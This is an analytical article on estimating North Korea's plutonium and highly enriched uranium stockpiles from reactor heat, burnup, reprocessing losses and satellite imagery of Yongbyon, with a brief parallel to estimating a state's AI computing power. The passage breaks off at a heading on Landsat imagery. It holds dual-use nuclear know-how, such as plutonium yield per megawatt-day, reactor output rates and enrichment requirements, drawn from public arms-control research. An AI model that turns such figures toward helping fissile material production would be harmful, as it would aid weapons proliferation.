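# Estimating Fissile Material Stockpiles from Reactor Operations and Imagery, and the Comparison with Estimating a Rival's Computing Power

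## What is being estimated, and the kinds of evidence

Fissile material estimation means working out, from outside a country, how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) it holds. Fissile materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon, and states use these two in their weapons. Few nuclear-armed states publish their holdings. *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, draws on official declarations from the United States and the United Kingdom and gives its own estimates for six other nuclear-armed states. North Korea's holdings are harder to estimate than most because it can make both materials, is still building facilities, and has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

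Analysts who try to estimate a rival state's computing power for artificial intelligence must likewise infer a hidden stock from buildings, electricity, supplies and the owner's claims.

### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Both materials are made from natural uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes the two routes from natural uranium to a weapon.

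On the uranium route, a plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium gas into slightly lighter and heavier fractions. One centrifuge achieves very little enrichment, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU), and a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year. Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors burn fuel of up to 5 per cent. Weapon-grade HEU usually exceeds 90 per cent, because purer material allows a smaller explosive. The 20 per cent line is a regulatory convention, and Friess and colleagues note that uranium above 10 per cent could in theory make a practical weapon.

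Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, because it emits relatively few stray neutrons and little heat. Plutonium in spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is only 50–60 per cent plutonium-239, though even this would work in a simple bomb.

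A reactor is much easier for an outside observer to observe than a centrifuge hall, because it has to release its heat into a river or the air, while a centrifuge hall looks like a large shed with some cooling equipment.

The amount of material sets a ceiling on the number of weapons. The Congressional Research Service, in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), puts it a little more cautiously: production "in large part determines" how many warheads a country can build, and of what type. If each weapon used only one of the two materials, the ceiling would be

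maximum weapons = (plutonium held ÷ plutonium per weapon) + (HEU held ÷ HEU per weapon)

Converting a stockpile into a number of warheads is harder when designs combine both materials, and the amounts per weapon are secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses an accounting unit called a significant quantity, which for HEU is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kg of 90 per cent material. A design that needed only 15 kg of uranium-235 would yield two-thirds more weapons from the same stock than one that needed 25 kg. A state may also leave material unused. The Congressional Research Service cites outside experts who estimate that North Korea has material for up to 90 warheads but has assembled only about 50. An estimate in kilograms is therefore more reliable than a warhead count derived from it.

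### The accounting identity

Every stockpile estimate fills in the same line:

inventory = production − processing losses − material used in tests and other uses

Production is all the material the state has ever made. Plutonium is counted only once it has been separated, so the inventory excludes plutonium still in a reactor core or in unprocessed spent fuel. Processing losses are material that ends up in waste or stuck in equipment. Tests consume material, and other activities can too. Israel, for example, may have used up some of its HEU making tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of weapons. The estimate leaves out decay because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 lasts far longer. It also leaves out imports, which assumes there were none. That assumption is not always safe, since Friess and colleagues record that Israel may have illicitly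 acquired about 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965.

Most of the uncertainty in a stockpile estimate usually comes from production, as Pakistan's case shows. Friess and colleagues assume that Pakistan has produced 5.4 tonnes of HEU and used about 0.1 tonnes in tests, which leaves 5.3 tonnes, give or take 1.5. The margin of error is fifteen times the amount used in tests, so knowing that amount more precisely would hardly improve the estimate.

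Subtracting the material a state has used matters more when its stock is small. Suppose a state has made 100 kg of plutonium, give or take 10, and is known to have used exactly 30 kg. It has 70 kg left, still give or take 10, so a 10 per cent error in production becomes a 14 per cent error in inventory. North Korea's plutonium stock is small in this sense. The country announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and Friess and colleagues lower their plutonium estimate to allow for them. It is not publicly known how much plutonium each test used, or whether some of the devices used uranium instead.

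Friess and colleagues give a single number for North Korea's plutonium in their tables. They list its HEU as "uncertain" and put a wide range of outside estimates in a footnote.

### Where North Korea makes the material

Most of the known plants are in the Yongbyon nuclear complex, north of Pyongyang. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) has the fullest public inventory of them.

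- The 5 MWe reactor, a graphite-moderated reactor that burns natural uranium metal, makes North Korea's weapon plutonium and received its first core in 1985.
- The Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR) has a design capacity of 100 megawatts of heat and runs on low-enriched uranium; the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) dates the start of its commissioning to October 2023.
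- The Radiochemical Laboratory is the reprocessing plant, where plutonium leaves the spent fuel.
- The original enrichment hall occupies part of the plant that once made reactor fuel rods, and North Korea has enlarged it three times, most recently with an extension that was externally complete by late October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).
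- A second enrichment building at Yongbyon has two storeys and room for up to 28 cascades, by the IAEA's reckoning in a report of August 2026 that Reuters covered in *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*.
- The Kangson enrichment plant lies outside the complex, close to Pyongyang; the IAEA believes that it is older than the original hall at Yongbyon, and North Korea added an annex to it in 2024.

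Mines and a concentration plant at Pyongsan supply uranium. Yongbyon also has a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which yielded a little plutonium in the 1970s and has rarely run in recent years. North Korea began building two much larger graphite reactors, designed to produce 50 and 200 megawatts of electricity, but never finished them.

The reactor list is probably complete, since anyone hiding a reactor would also have to hide its heat. The list of enrichment plants is less certain. The Korea Times names a third location, Kusong, and The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were operating daily. An analyst who adds up the known enrichment halls cannot prove that there are no others.

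### When inspectors had access

According to the IAEA's 2022 report, its regular inspections in North Korea under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in May 1992, after the country submitted an initial declaration. The inspectors could not reconcile that declaration with what they found.

| Period | Access |
|---|---|
| May 1992 to 1994 | Inspections to check the initial declaration |
| November 1994 to December 2002 | Continuous presence at Yongbyon, to monitor a freeze on five facilities that North Korea had agreed with the United States |
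| December 2002 to July 2007 | None; North Korea lifted the freeze, told the inspectors to leave and announced its withdrawal from the treaty |
| July 2007 to April 2009 | Continuous presence again, to verify a shutdown agreed in six-country talks |
| Since 16 April 2009 | None |

The 5 MWe reactor was not running during either period when inspectors were continuously present. It ran from 2003 to 2007, with a break in 2005, while they were away. The inspectors left for the last time in 2009, and nine days later North Korea announced that year's reprocessing campaign. The reactor restarted in 2013. The inspectors therefore learned much about the plant but saw very little of the production. They had even less information about enrichment, because North Korea never declared an enrichment plant to the IAEA. A group of outside guests, not inspectors, saw the original enrichment hall in November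 2010.

### Four kinds of evidence

Analysts can use physics to calculate how much plutonium corresponds to a given amount of reactor heat, and how much HEU corresponds to a given number of SWU. This sets an upper limit on what a known plant could have made, whatever its owner claims. But the calculation needs inputs that cannot be derived from physics alone, above all how long the plant ran and how hard.

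Satellite imagery gives dates, dimensions and signatures (outward signs of activity such as steam, warm water or a working cooling unit), but it reveals much less about what happens inside buildings. When a large new building went up at Yongbyon, *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), from the North Korea website 38 North, inferred its purpose from its likeness to Kangson. The new building measured about 120 by 47 metres against Kangson's 116 by 47, the construction and security were similar, and pillars suggested a floor isolated from vibration. The inference was reasonable, though 38 North still called Kangson itself only a "suspected" enrichment plant. The IAEA had met the same limit in 2022, when it could not determine what a new annex to the original hall was for. By 2024 it was reporting signs that the annex was operating along with the rest of the facility.

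Even when an event is well observed, the quantity of material may remain uncertain. In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security treated steam generation as one sign of a reprocessing campaign. It called the amount of plutonium uncertain but considered four to six kilograms reasonable. The imagery record is also incomplete, because the IAEA has had commercial high-resolution images only since 2001, too late to cover the Yongbyon reactor's first years.

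Inspectors with access to a site can establish facts that satellite imagery cannot, such as the design of a plant, the number of fuel rods, and the composition of a sample. But what they learn goes out of date. In 2007 the operator at Yongbyon told inspectors that two full core loads of fuel had gone to the reactor since 2003, which agreed with the IAEA's own estimate of the remaining fuel. Yet the rods inspectors saw in 2009 were too few for the three cores the reactor has needed since 2013, and the IAEA cannot determine where the rest came from. Presumably North Korea made new rods or had an uncounted store.

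The state's own disclosures are individually the least trustworthy evidence, but they are sometimes the most informative. North Korea does not disclose the size of its arsenal. When its media showed Kim Jong Un touring a new enrichment plant in June 2026, they left out the location, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* points out. According to Reuters, the IAEA identified the plant by matching the photographs with satellite images taken during the construction of a new building at Yongbyon, apparently the one that 38 North had singled out a year before. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* uses the spacing of the machines in such photographs to calculate how many cascades would fit into a building of known width. Photographs can show that centrifuges are present, but not how well they work,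 how many hours they run or what enrichment they reach, and the government chooses what to photograph.

### Computing terms, and three meanings of accumulated compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training is the process that produces a model from data, and a training run is one such job from start to finish. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips along with their power supply and cooling. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind these chips perform in enormous numbers; FLOP/s is the rate. Manufacturers quote a peak rate. Real work falls short of it, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and utilisation is the share of the peak that they actually achieve. Together these give

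operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

"Accumulated compute" can mean three different things, and estimates of it are easy to misread unless the text says which.

A country's stock of chips can be calculated much like its stock of fissile material, by taking the chips it has acquired and subtracting those that have failed, gone out of service or left the country. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often add up the chips' peak computing speeds instead of counting units.

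The total number of operations the chips have performed so far corresponds to the total heat a reactor has produced. Unlike running a reactor, computing leaves behind no material, only the models and whatever else the chips computed.

The size of the largest single training run is the number of operations used to train one model. It depends on how many chips the owner can connect and use for one task, and for how long. A country with many chips scattered among many firms may never have carried out a very large run.

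A state's total computation in a year can be far larger than the computation used in its largest training run. A hypothetical state with one million chips, each with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, running around the clock at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in a year. If its largest training run used 100,000 of those chips for 100 days at the same utilisation, the run would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than 3 per cent of the year's total.

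## From reactor heat to kilograms of plutonium

A reactor's heat and its plutonium both come from fission in the fuel, so an analyst who knows how much heat a reactor has released can estimate how much plutonium it has made. For the 5 MWe reactor at Yongbyon, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The production formula

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going. Some of the others escape from the core or are absorbed by its structural materials, and uranium-238 absorbs many of the rest. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of 24 minutes. The neptunium decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, *Verifying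 North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, 2021).

One megawatt of heat sustained for a day amounts to 8.64 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules. Releasing that much energy takes about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions, which use up slightly more than a gram of uranium. If uranium-238 captures 84 neutrons for every 100 fissions, the same megawatt-day leaves about 0.9 g of plutonium in the fuel. This gives

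plutonium (g) ≈ thermal power (MWth) × full-power days × yield (g per megawatt-day)

Full-power days are calendar days multiplied by the capacity factor, which is the heat a reactor produced as a share of what it could have produced at full power. A reactor that runs for 100 days at half power accumulates 50 full-power days. Analysts infer operating days mainly from satellite images.

The usual yield for the 5 MWe reactor is 0.9 g. Park and Hong (2019), in *An Estimation of Plutonium Inventories of 5MWe Yongbyon Reactor with MCNP6*, attribute it to David Albright, a physicist who has published estimates of North Korea's plutonium since the early 1990s. Because heat also equals the mass of fuel multiplied by its burnup, the same formula works for a whole core:

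plutonium (g) ≈ fuel (t) × burnup (MWd/t) × yield (g per megawatt-day)

### Why the yield falls as burnup rises

As plutonium builds up in the fuel, neutrons split some of it, which produces heat but destroys the plutonium. Other neutrons turn plutonium-239 into heavier isotopes that weapon designers do not want. These losses grow the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so each further megawatt-day adds less plutonium than the one before.

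Park and Hong calculated the effect with two computer programs. MCNP6 follows simulated neutrons through a detailed model of the core, while ORIGEN-S does a simpler calculation that treats all the fuel as a single point. The table shows the highest yield from each program, then average yields, which are Park and Hong's plutonium masses divided by the heat from a 50-tonne core.

| Burnup (MWd/t) | Yield with MCNP6 (g/MWd) | Yield with ORIGEN-S (g/MWd) |
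|---|---|---|
| 80–100 (highest yield) | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 222 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 444 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 667 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The fixed value of 0.9 lies between the two programs' results at every burnup below the peak. It is a reasonable compromise, but if the detailed model is right, it is a little too high for heavily used fuel. The choice of program affects the yield more than burnup does, because the two programs' results differ by 15 to 20 per cent, while the yield in the detailed model falls by only about 9 per cent between its peak and a burnup of 667 MWd/t.

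The plutonium's quality falls along with the yield as burnup rises. Park and Hong take 93 per cent plutonium-239 as the lower limit for weapon-grade material. The plutonium falls to that limit at 835 MWd/t according to ORIGEN-S and at 1,247 MWd/t according to MCNP6. The reactor could run to about 3,540 MWd/t before the chain reaction died out, but by then the plutonium would be about 85 per cent plutonium-239. An operator making weapon material therefore unloads the fuel long before it is exhausted.

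### One year's output, and the reactor's true power

With a thermal power of 25 MWth and a capacity factor of 80 per cent, the 5 MWe reactor would produce in a year

25 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 6,600 g, or 6.6 kg

In *How Much Plutonium Could Have been Produced in the DPRK IRT Reactor?*, Dreicer reports that Albright used a capacity factor of 80 per cent for an upper bound. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, gave a slightly lower ceiling in 38 North's 2021 interview *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles*. He said the reactor could make at most 6 kg of plutonium a year, which corresponds to 25 MWth at a capacity factor of 73 per cent.

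Hecker's ceiling is a practical limit. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that the reactor would make 8.1 kg a year if it ran at 25 MWth without stopping, which no reactor of this kind does. Their more realistic case, in which it runs at 22.5 MWth for 75 per cent of the year, gives 5.6 kg.

Published work puts the reactor's full thermal power at either 20 or 25 MWth. Using the lower figure lowers every estimate by a fifth, so the 6.6 kg above becomes 5.3 kg. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, cited reports of 20 to 30 MWth and called it a 25 MWth reactor. Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) write in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* that analysts originally believed the figure was 20 MWth. At that power, the plant would have converted 25 per cent of its heat into electricity, which is suspiciously high because the similar British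 Calder Hall reactors converted only 18 per cent.

In January 2004 Ri Hong Sop, the director of the Yongbyon complex, told a delegation from Stanford University that the reactor's design power was 25 MWth. The control-room dials showed it running at that level during the visit. A host can choose what visitors see, but 25 MWth also implies a more believable efficiency of 20 per cent, so it is probably the better figure for full power. The formula needs the average heat output over the whole period, which also depends on how often the reactor has run at full power. A reactor rated at 25 MWth that is often shut down may make less plutonium than a 20 MWth reactor that runs steadily.

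### One core's output, and a conflict over refuelling

The reactor holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal. If the operators unload it at a burnup of 650 MWd/t, the core contains

50 × 650 × 0.9 ≈ 29,000 g, or 29 kg

Irradiating fifty tonnes to 650 MWd/t produces 32,500 megawatt-days of heat, which takes 1,300 full-power days at 25 MWth. At a capacity factor of 80 per cent, reaching that burnup would take nearly four and a half years, or more than five and a half at 20 MWth.

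VERTIC, CNS and RUSI's *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, which describes a model built by three research institutes, says that North Korean officials gave 600–700 MWd/t as the typical burnup at discharge. It also says that the officials described refuelling every two to three years. Both statements cannot be true of the same core, as the formula shows for a reactor at 25 MWth and 80 per cent:

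| Time in the reactor | Burnup (MWd/t) | Plutonium in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 292 | 13 kg |
| 3 years | 438 | 20 kg |
| 4.5 years | about 650 | 29 kg |

The three institutes cite Braun and colleagues for what the officials said. In that account, however, the 600–700 MWd/t range comes from a remark by Ri about storage. He said that fuel unloaded at that burnup could stay in water for up to five years before its metal casing began to corrode, but he did not say that the operators always waited for that burnup. The range does fit the fuel unloaded in 1994, which had been in the reactor for up to eight years. For that fuel, De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt use a range of 500–700 MWd/t from earlier work by Albright and O'Neill.

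Later cores came out much sooner. The operators unloaded the January 2003 core at the end of March 2005, after about two years. Ri explained that its fuel rods were already at least ten years old when they were loaded, and the staff did not trust the casings to last. Park and Hong put that core's burnup at 222–311 MWd/t, less than half of 650 MWd/t.

An analyst who assumed 650 MWd/t for all five cores that the reactor used between 1986 and 2018 would estimate about 146 kg of plutonium, nearly twice the most detailed published estimate. Counting heat year by year avoids the problem almost entirely, because the date of unloading then affects only the small decline in yield. Burnup at discharge still affects the plutonium's quality and how much of it is available at a given date.

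### What core simulations add

Fuel rods in the middle of a reactor receive more neutrons than rods at the edge. Core simulations calculate this difference, which a single yield figure leaves out. For their MCNP6 calculation, Park and Hong modelled 801 fuel channels with ten rods in each. They divided a quarter of the core into 2,140 zones and tracked how the composition of the fuel in each zone changed over time. A later version of the work, *An estimation of weapon-grade plutonium production from 5 MWe YongByon reactor* (Park and Hong, 2020), used the distribution of plutonium over the core to estimate how much the operators would have obtained by unloading only some of the rods. That estimate is relevant to 1989, when the reactor stopped for 70–100 days and North Korea may have removed part or all of the first core.

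De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt used a different program, ONIX, which anyone can download and check. They simulated a single fuel channel with its surrounding graphite, repeated endlessly in every direction. This is simpler than a full-core model but leaves out neutron leakage, which may be one reason their yields are higher than Park and Hong's. Their figure of 8.1 kg for a year of uninterrupted operation equals 0.89 g per megawatt-day, close to Albright's 0.9.

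Any simulation based on public information lacks some details. Jung, Kim and Kim (2021) modelled the reactor with two programs and had to treat the rearrangement of fuel rods as an unknown.

The simulations support the simple formula. When Park and Hong recalculated the plutonium made up to the end of 2015, the full-core model gave totals 4.3–5.5 per cent lower than an earlier estimate by Hecker and two colleagues, and the simpler ORIGEN-S calculation gave totals 11.7–12.6 per cent higher. This checks the yield but not the operating history, because, at least in the 2019 version, Park and Hong calculated each core's burnup by running Albright's formula backwards from the earlier plutonium estimates. If those estimates assumed too many or too few days of operation, the simulated totals contain the same error.

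### How much plutonium the reactor has made

The three institutes cite Park and Hong's 2020 paper for a total of 46.7–76.6 kg of plutonium produced by the end of the 2019 campaign. For the years after 2015, the low and high ends depend on the two researchers' assumptions about the capacity factor and how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate 77.0 kg of plutonium, give or take 9.9 kg, from 1986 to 2020. They assume that the first core stayed in place until 1994 and that four more campaigns followed. For each of these four, they calculate a low case of 20 MWth at a 70 per cent capacity factor and a high case of 25 MWth at 80 per cent. Average heat output during these campaigns is therefore between 14 and 20 MW, or 17 MW give or take about 18 per cent.

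| Operating period | Hecker and colleagues, as used by Park and Hong (separated) | Park and Hong, full-core model | de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1994 | 20–30 kg, plus less than 2 kg from before the 1989 shutdown | 18.5–26.9 kg, plus the same | 27.6 ± 1.8 kg |
| 2003–2005 | 10–14 kg | 9.5–13.2 kg | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |
| 2005–2007 | about 8 kg | about 7.7 kg | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
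| 2013–2015 | 5.5–8 kg | 5.3–7.7 kg | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| 2016–2018 | not included | not included | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |

The estimates agree well for 2003–2005 and differ most for 2013–2015, because they assume different operating histories for the later period. Braun and colleagues describe the reactor as running intermittently at low power in those years, with a likely shutdown for part of 2014. They thought the core held less than 6 kg of plutonium near the end of 2015. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt applied the same capacity factors as for every other campaign and got twice as much. If Braun and colleagues are right, the total of 77 kg is about 6 kg too high.

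The evidence for 2005–2007 is mixed. Satellite images seemed to show the reactor stopping and starting often, which would support the lower figure. In November 2006 Ri told the Stanford delegation that this was wrong and that the staff had reduced power only for planned inspections. A steady run at 25 MWth would support the higher figure.

The margin on the first core also looks too narrow. At Albright's yield, a burnup of 500–700 MWd/t in 50 tonnes of fuel corresponds to 22.5–31.5 kg, or 27 ± 4.5 kg. The published margin is 1.8 kg. With the wider margin, the uncertainty in the total would be closer to 13 kg than 10.

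De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also considered whether North Korea unloaded a full core in 1989, at a burnup of 185 MWd/t. By Albright's formula, that core would have held about 8 kg of plutonium. Because fresh fuel would have replaced it, the reactor would have made more plutonium by 1994 than in the main scenario, and the 2020 stockpile would be about 5 kg larger.

Totals from different authors are not always comparable. The three institutes list Hecker's figure of 25–48 kg as an estimate of cumulative production, but Hecker called it an inventory, net of losses and tests. All of these totals also leave out the operating cycle that began in July 2021. In a good year the reactor adds 5 or 6 kg.

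### Losses in reprocessing

At the Radiochemical Laboratory, workers strip the casing from the spent fuel rods, dissolve the metal in nitric acid and use solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. The three institutes assume that 15 per cent of the plutonium is lost in this process. Most of the loss occurs when workers remove the casing, because the later chemical stages are usually very efficient.

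The fuel unloaded in 1994 probably suffered higher losses. Its magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in water unless operators carefully control the acidity of the storage pond. The staff at Yongbyon had not managed this, and inspectors found in 1994 that some casings had already corroded. American specialists began sealing the rods in new containers in 1996, and the fuel stayed in the pond until North Korea reprocessed it in 2003. An expert told the three institutes privately that losses at the casing stage would have been very high.

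The institutes nevertheless apply the 15 per cent loss rate to every batch, including later fuel that spent much less time in water. The rate is probably too low for the 1994 fuel and too high for the rest. The 1994 fuel matters more because it was the largest batch. If it contained 27.6 kg of plutonium and the operators lost 30 per cent instead of 15, North Korea would have about 4 kg less than the model's estimate.

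De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume a loss of 10 per cent in reprocessing and another 10 per cent when the plutonium is made into metal parts. Together, these losses reduce their 77 kg to 62.4 kg. A single loss of 15 per cent would leave 65.5 kg. The 3 kg difference is small compared with the uncertainty in production, but it is more than half of what one weapon might need.

### How much plutonium the ELWR could add

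The ELWR produces up to 100 MW of heat, four times as much as the 5 MWe reactor, but it makes less plutonium per unit of heat. Its fuel is enriched, reportedly to about 3.5 per cent uranium-235, and the extra uranium-235 absorbs more of the neutrons, leaving fewer for uranium-238. Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, simulated the core and found that it would make about 9.8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in 200 days at full power, or 0.49 g per megawatt-day.

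By then the plutonium-239 content has fallen to 90 per cent, Park and Glaser's limit for weapon-grade material, so the operators would have to stop the reactor and replace the fuel. If each refuelling took 30 days, the reactor could make about 15.5 kg a year. If it were run for electricity instead, it would make 11.8–13.6 kg of plutonium a year, of which only 69–77 per cent would be plutonium-239.

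In 2021, before the ELWR started, Hecker told 38 North that it could "roughly double" the plutonium production of the 5 MWe reactor if North Korea ran it for weapon material. His figure is lower than those from later simulations, whether he meant 12 kg a year from both reactors together or from the ELWR alone. Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* that up to 20 kg a year was possible with fuel enriched to 1.75 per cent or less. According to Open Nuclear Network's summary of the paper, that output would require very fast refuelling. The outages observed so far have lasted several weeks, which makes up to 15 kg a year more realistic.

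Park and Glaser doubt that this would be a good use of North Korea's centrifuges. Replacing the core so often would require about 25,000 SWU a year, compared with 7,100–10,700 SWU if the reactor only generated electricity. They call the joint production of plutonium and tritium a "rather inefficient strategy" unless North Korea reuses the uranium in the spent fuel. The same 25,000 SWU could make roughly 125 kg of weapon-grade HEU. Hecker considers 25 kg of HEU or 5 kg of plutonium per weapon reasonable. At those amounts, the HEU would be enough for five weapons and the plutonium for three.

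The comparison changes if North Korea does reuse the uranium. Fuel removed after 200 days still contains about 3 per cent uranium-235 and needs little further enrichment. Park and Glaser calculate that recycling it would reduce the requirement to about 5,400 SWU a year, enough for only one HEU weapon. North Korea would have to reprocess the fuel anyway to extract the plutonium, and reprocessing also separates the uranium.

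The bigger obstacle is therefore reprocessing. The ELWR burns ceramic uranium dioxide, and the Radiochemical Laboratory has only handled metal fuel from the 5 MWe reactor. Park and Glaser say ceramic fuel is technically harder to reprocess, and conclude that making plutonium in the ELWR may not be viable for now. The three institutes consider the necessary changes slow but achievable.

North Korea might also avoid this problem by using a different core. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security argued that light-water reactors can make weapon-grade plutonium efficiently if the core is specially designed. Park and Glaser mention one such design, in which more highly enriched rods keep the reaction going while separate rods of natural or depleted uranium absorb neutrons. Those separate rods could be metal, which would make the plutonium easier to extract. Park and Glaser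 did not simulate this design because too little is known about the reactor.

North Korea may want the ELWR for tritium instead, which Park and Glaser consider the reactor's most attractive military product. They estimate that it could make 48–82 g a year. If the reactor were set up to make the most tritium per cycle, its plutonium would fall below weapon grade.

A reactor's purpose affects how often it has to stop. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI's *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Material Inventory* compares a power reactor that uses three loads of fuel in ten years with a plutonium producer that uses four loads a year.

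## Satellite signs that the reactor and the reprocessing plant are running

Analysts estimate the operating days in the production formula mainly from satellite images, by looking for signs of the heat that a running reactor has to release. These signs are good evidence that a reactor is on, but much weaker evidence of its power level.

### The cooling tower and the river

The 5 MWe reactor originally released its waste heat through a cooling tower. In such a tower, hot water drips through packing while air rises past it and carries off the heat as water vapour. The air leaves almost saturated, and some of the vapour condenses into a white plume.

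The size of the plume depends heavily on the weather. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, calculated the plume from a large tower at Seversk, a Russian plutonium site, assuming the same heat output in every case. With air at 20 °C and 80 per cent humidity, the plume stayed visible for 50 to 500 metres, depending on how turbulent the air was. At 50 per cent humidity, the range fell to 20 to 200 metres.

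A plume may hardly form in dry desert air, so Zhang and von Hippel expected trouble monitoring Israel's Dimona reactor. A plume is also hard to see against snow in visible light. An operator could suppress it by mixing outside air into the tower, but the tower would lose much of its cooling capacity unless that air was very dry.

This may be relevant to the dispute over how often the reactor stopped in 2005–2007, when the cooling tower was still standing. If analysts relied on the tower's plume, they may have counted some stops when the reactor was running but the air was too warm and dry for the plume to be visible.

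North Korea demolished the cooling tower in June 2008. Since restarting in 2013, the reactor has used water from the Kuryong River for cooling. The warmed water returns to the river through an outlet visible in high-resolution images. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI use this discharge as a sign of operation, together with vehicle activity and, when available, thermal images.

Flowing water shows that the pumps are on, but not that the reactor is running. A reactor needs cooling for some time after it shuts down, and engineers run a new plant's pumps before they load any fuel. The second possibility led to an open disagreement about the ELWR. In November 2025, 38 North interpreted the ELWR's intermittent discharge as a sign that the reactor was still being tested and had no fuel. By then, the IAEA had been describing it as an operating reactor for well over a year.

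In December 2023, the IAEA (2023) said that the reactor's discharge water was warm, and took this as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. It later gave as evidence that, during a cold spell that month, ice had melted in the river and steam was rising from the outflow. On 5 December 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security found melted snow around the same outlet. Pumps running in a reactor without fuel would explain the flow of water but hardly the melted ice, so the IAEA's view is more convincing.

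Melted snow and ice indicate heat only roughly, and only in winter. Melted snow on a roof is weaker evidence of a running reactor than melted snow at an outlet, because people also heat buildings where no reactor is running. The Institute saw both at the ELWR, though the melting on the turbine building's roof was light.

The same image showed steam rising from the turbine building of the 5 MWe reactor while hot water ran into the river. Steam there is strong evidence that the reactor is running, because the turbine runs on steam made with the reactor's heat. The absence of visible steam is much weaker evidence that the reactor is shut down, because warm air can keep the vapour from condensing and a reactor can make plutonium while its turbine is idle.

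Vehicles are the least reliable sign, because a truck beside a reactor may be carrying either fuel or building materials. According to 38 North, workers resealed or replaced the roof of the 5 MWe reactor and painted its walls between April and August 2025, and by November they were building docking bays outside. The reactor seems to have run throughout this work.

### Why a warm river does not give the reactor's power

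The heat carried off by cooling water follows a simple rule. Warming one cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 million joules, so

waste heat (MW) ≈ 4.2 × flow (m³/s) × temperature rise (°C)

When the 5 MWe reactor produces 25 MW of heat and converts 5 MW of it to electricity, it has to release the remaining 20 MW. The cooling water leaves about 5 °C warmer than it arrived if the pumps move 1 m³ a second, and about 10 °C warmer if they move half as much.

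| Flow | 5 MW of waste heat | 10 MW | 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m³/s | 2.4 °C | 4.8 °C | 9.5 °C |
| 1 m³/s | 1.2 °C | 2.4 °C | 4.8 °C |
| 2 m³/s | 0.6 °C | 1.2 °C | 2.4 °C |

A rise of 4.8 °C could therefore mean 20 MW or 10 MW, depending on the flow of cooling water. An analyst who measured the temperature perfectly would still need the flow, and an image of the water's surface shows neither its depth nor its speed. Changes in temperature would at least track changes in power if the pumps always ran at the same rate, but an outsider cannot check that they do.

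The reactor's sixth operating cycle shows how much the plutonium estimate depends on the missing number. The cycle began in July 2021, when the IAEA saw cooling water again after two and a half years without signs of operation, as Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* reports. It ended in August 2024. A reactor running at 25 MWth with a capacity factor of 80 per cent would have made about 20 kg of plutonium in that time, but the Institute for Science and International Security considers 4 to 6 kg reasonable for the 2025 reprocessing campaign, which presumably handled this fuel.

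If reprocessing loses 15 per cent, four to six kilograms would correspond to an average of only about 5–7 MW over the whole cycle. Long shutdowns cannot easily explain such a low average, at least in the last full year. The IAEA counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each between August 2023 and August 2024, and one of up to 26 days. If the short ones lasted three days on average, the reactor was off for about 59 days, or 16 per cent of the year. Either the old reactor ran far below its rated power, the campaign covered only part of the core, or the Institute's figure is too low, and the satellite record is consistent with all three.

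### Thermal images from Landsat

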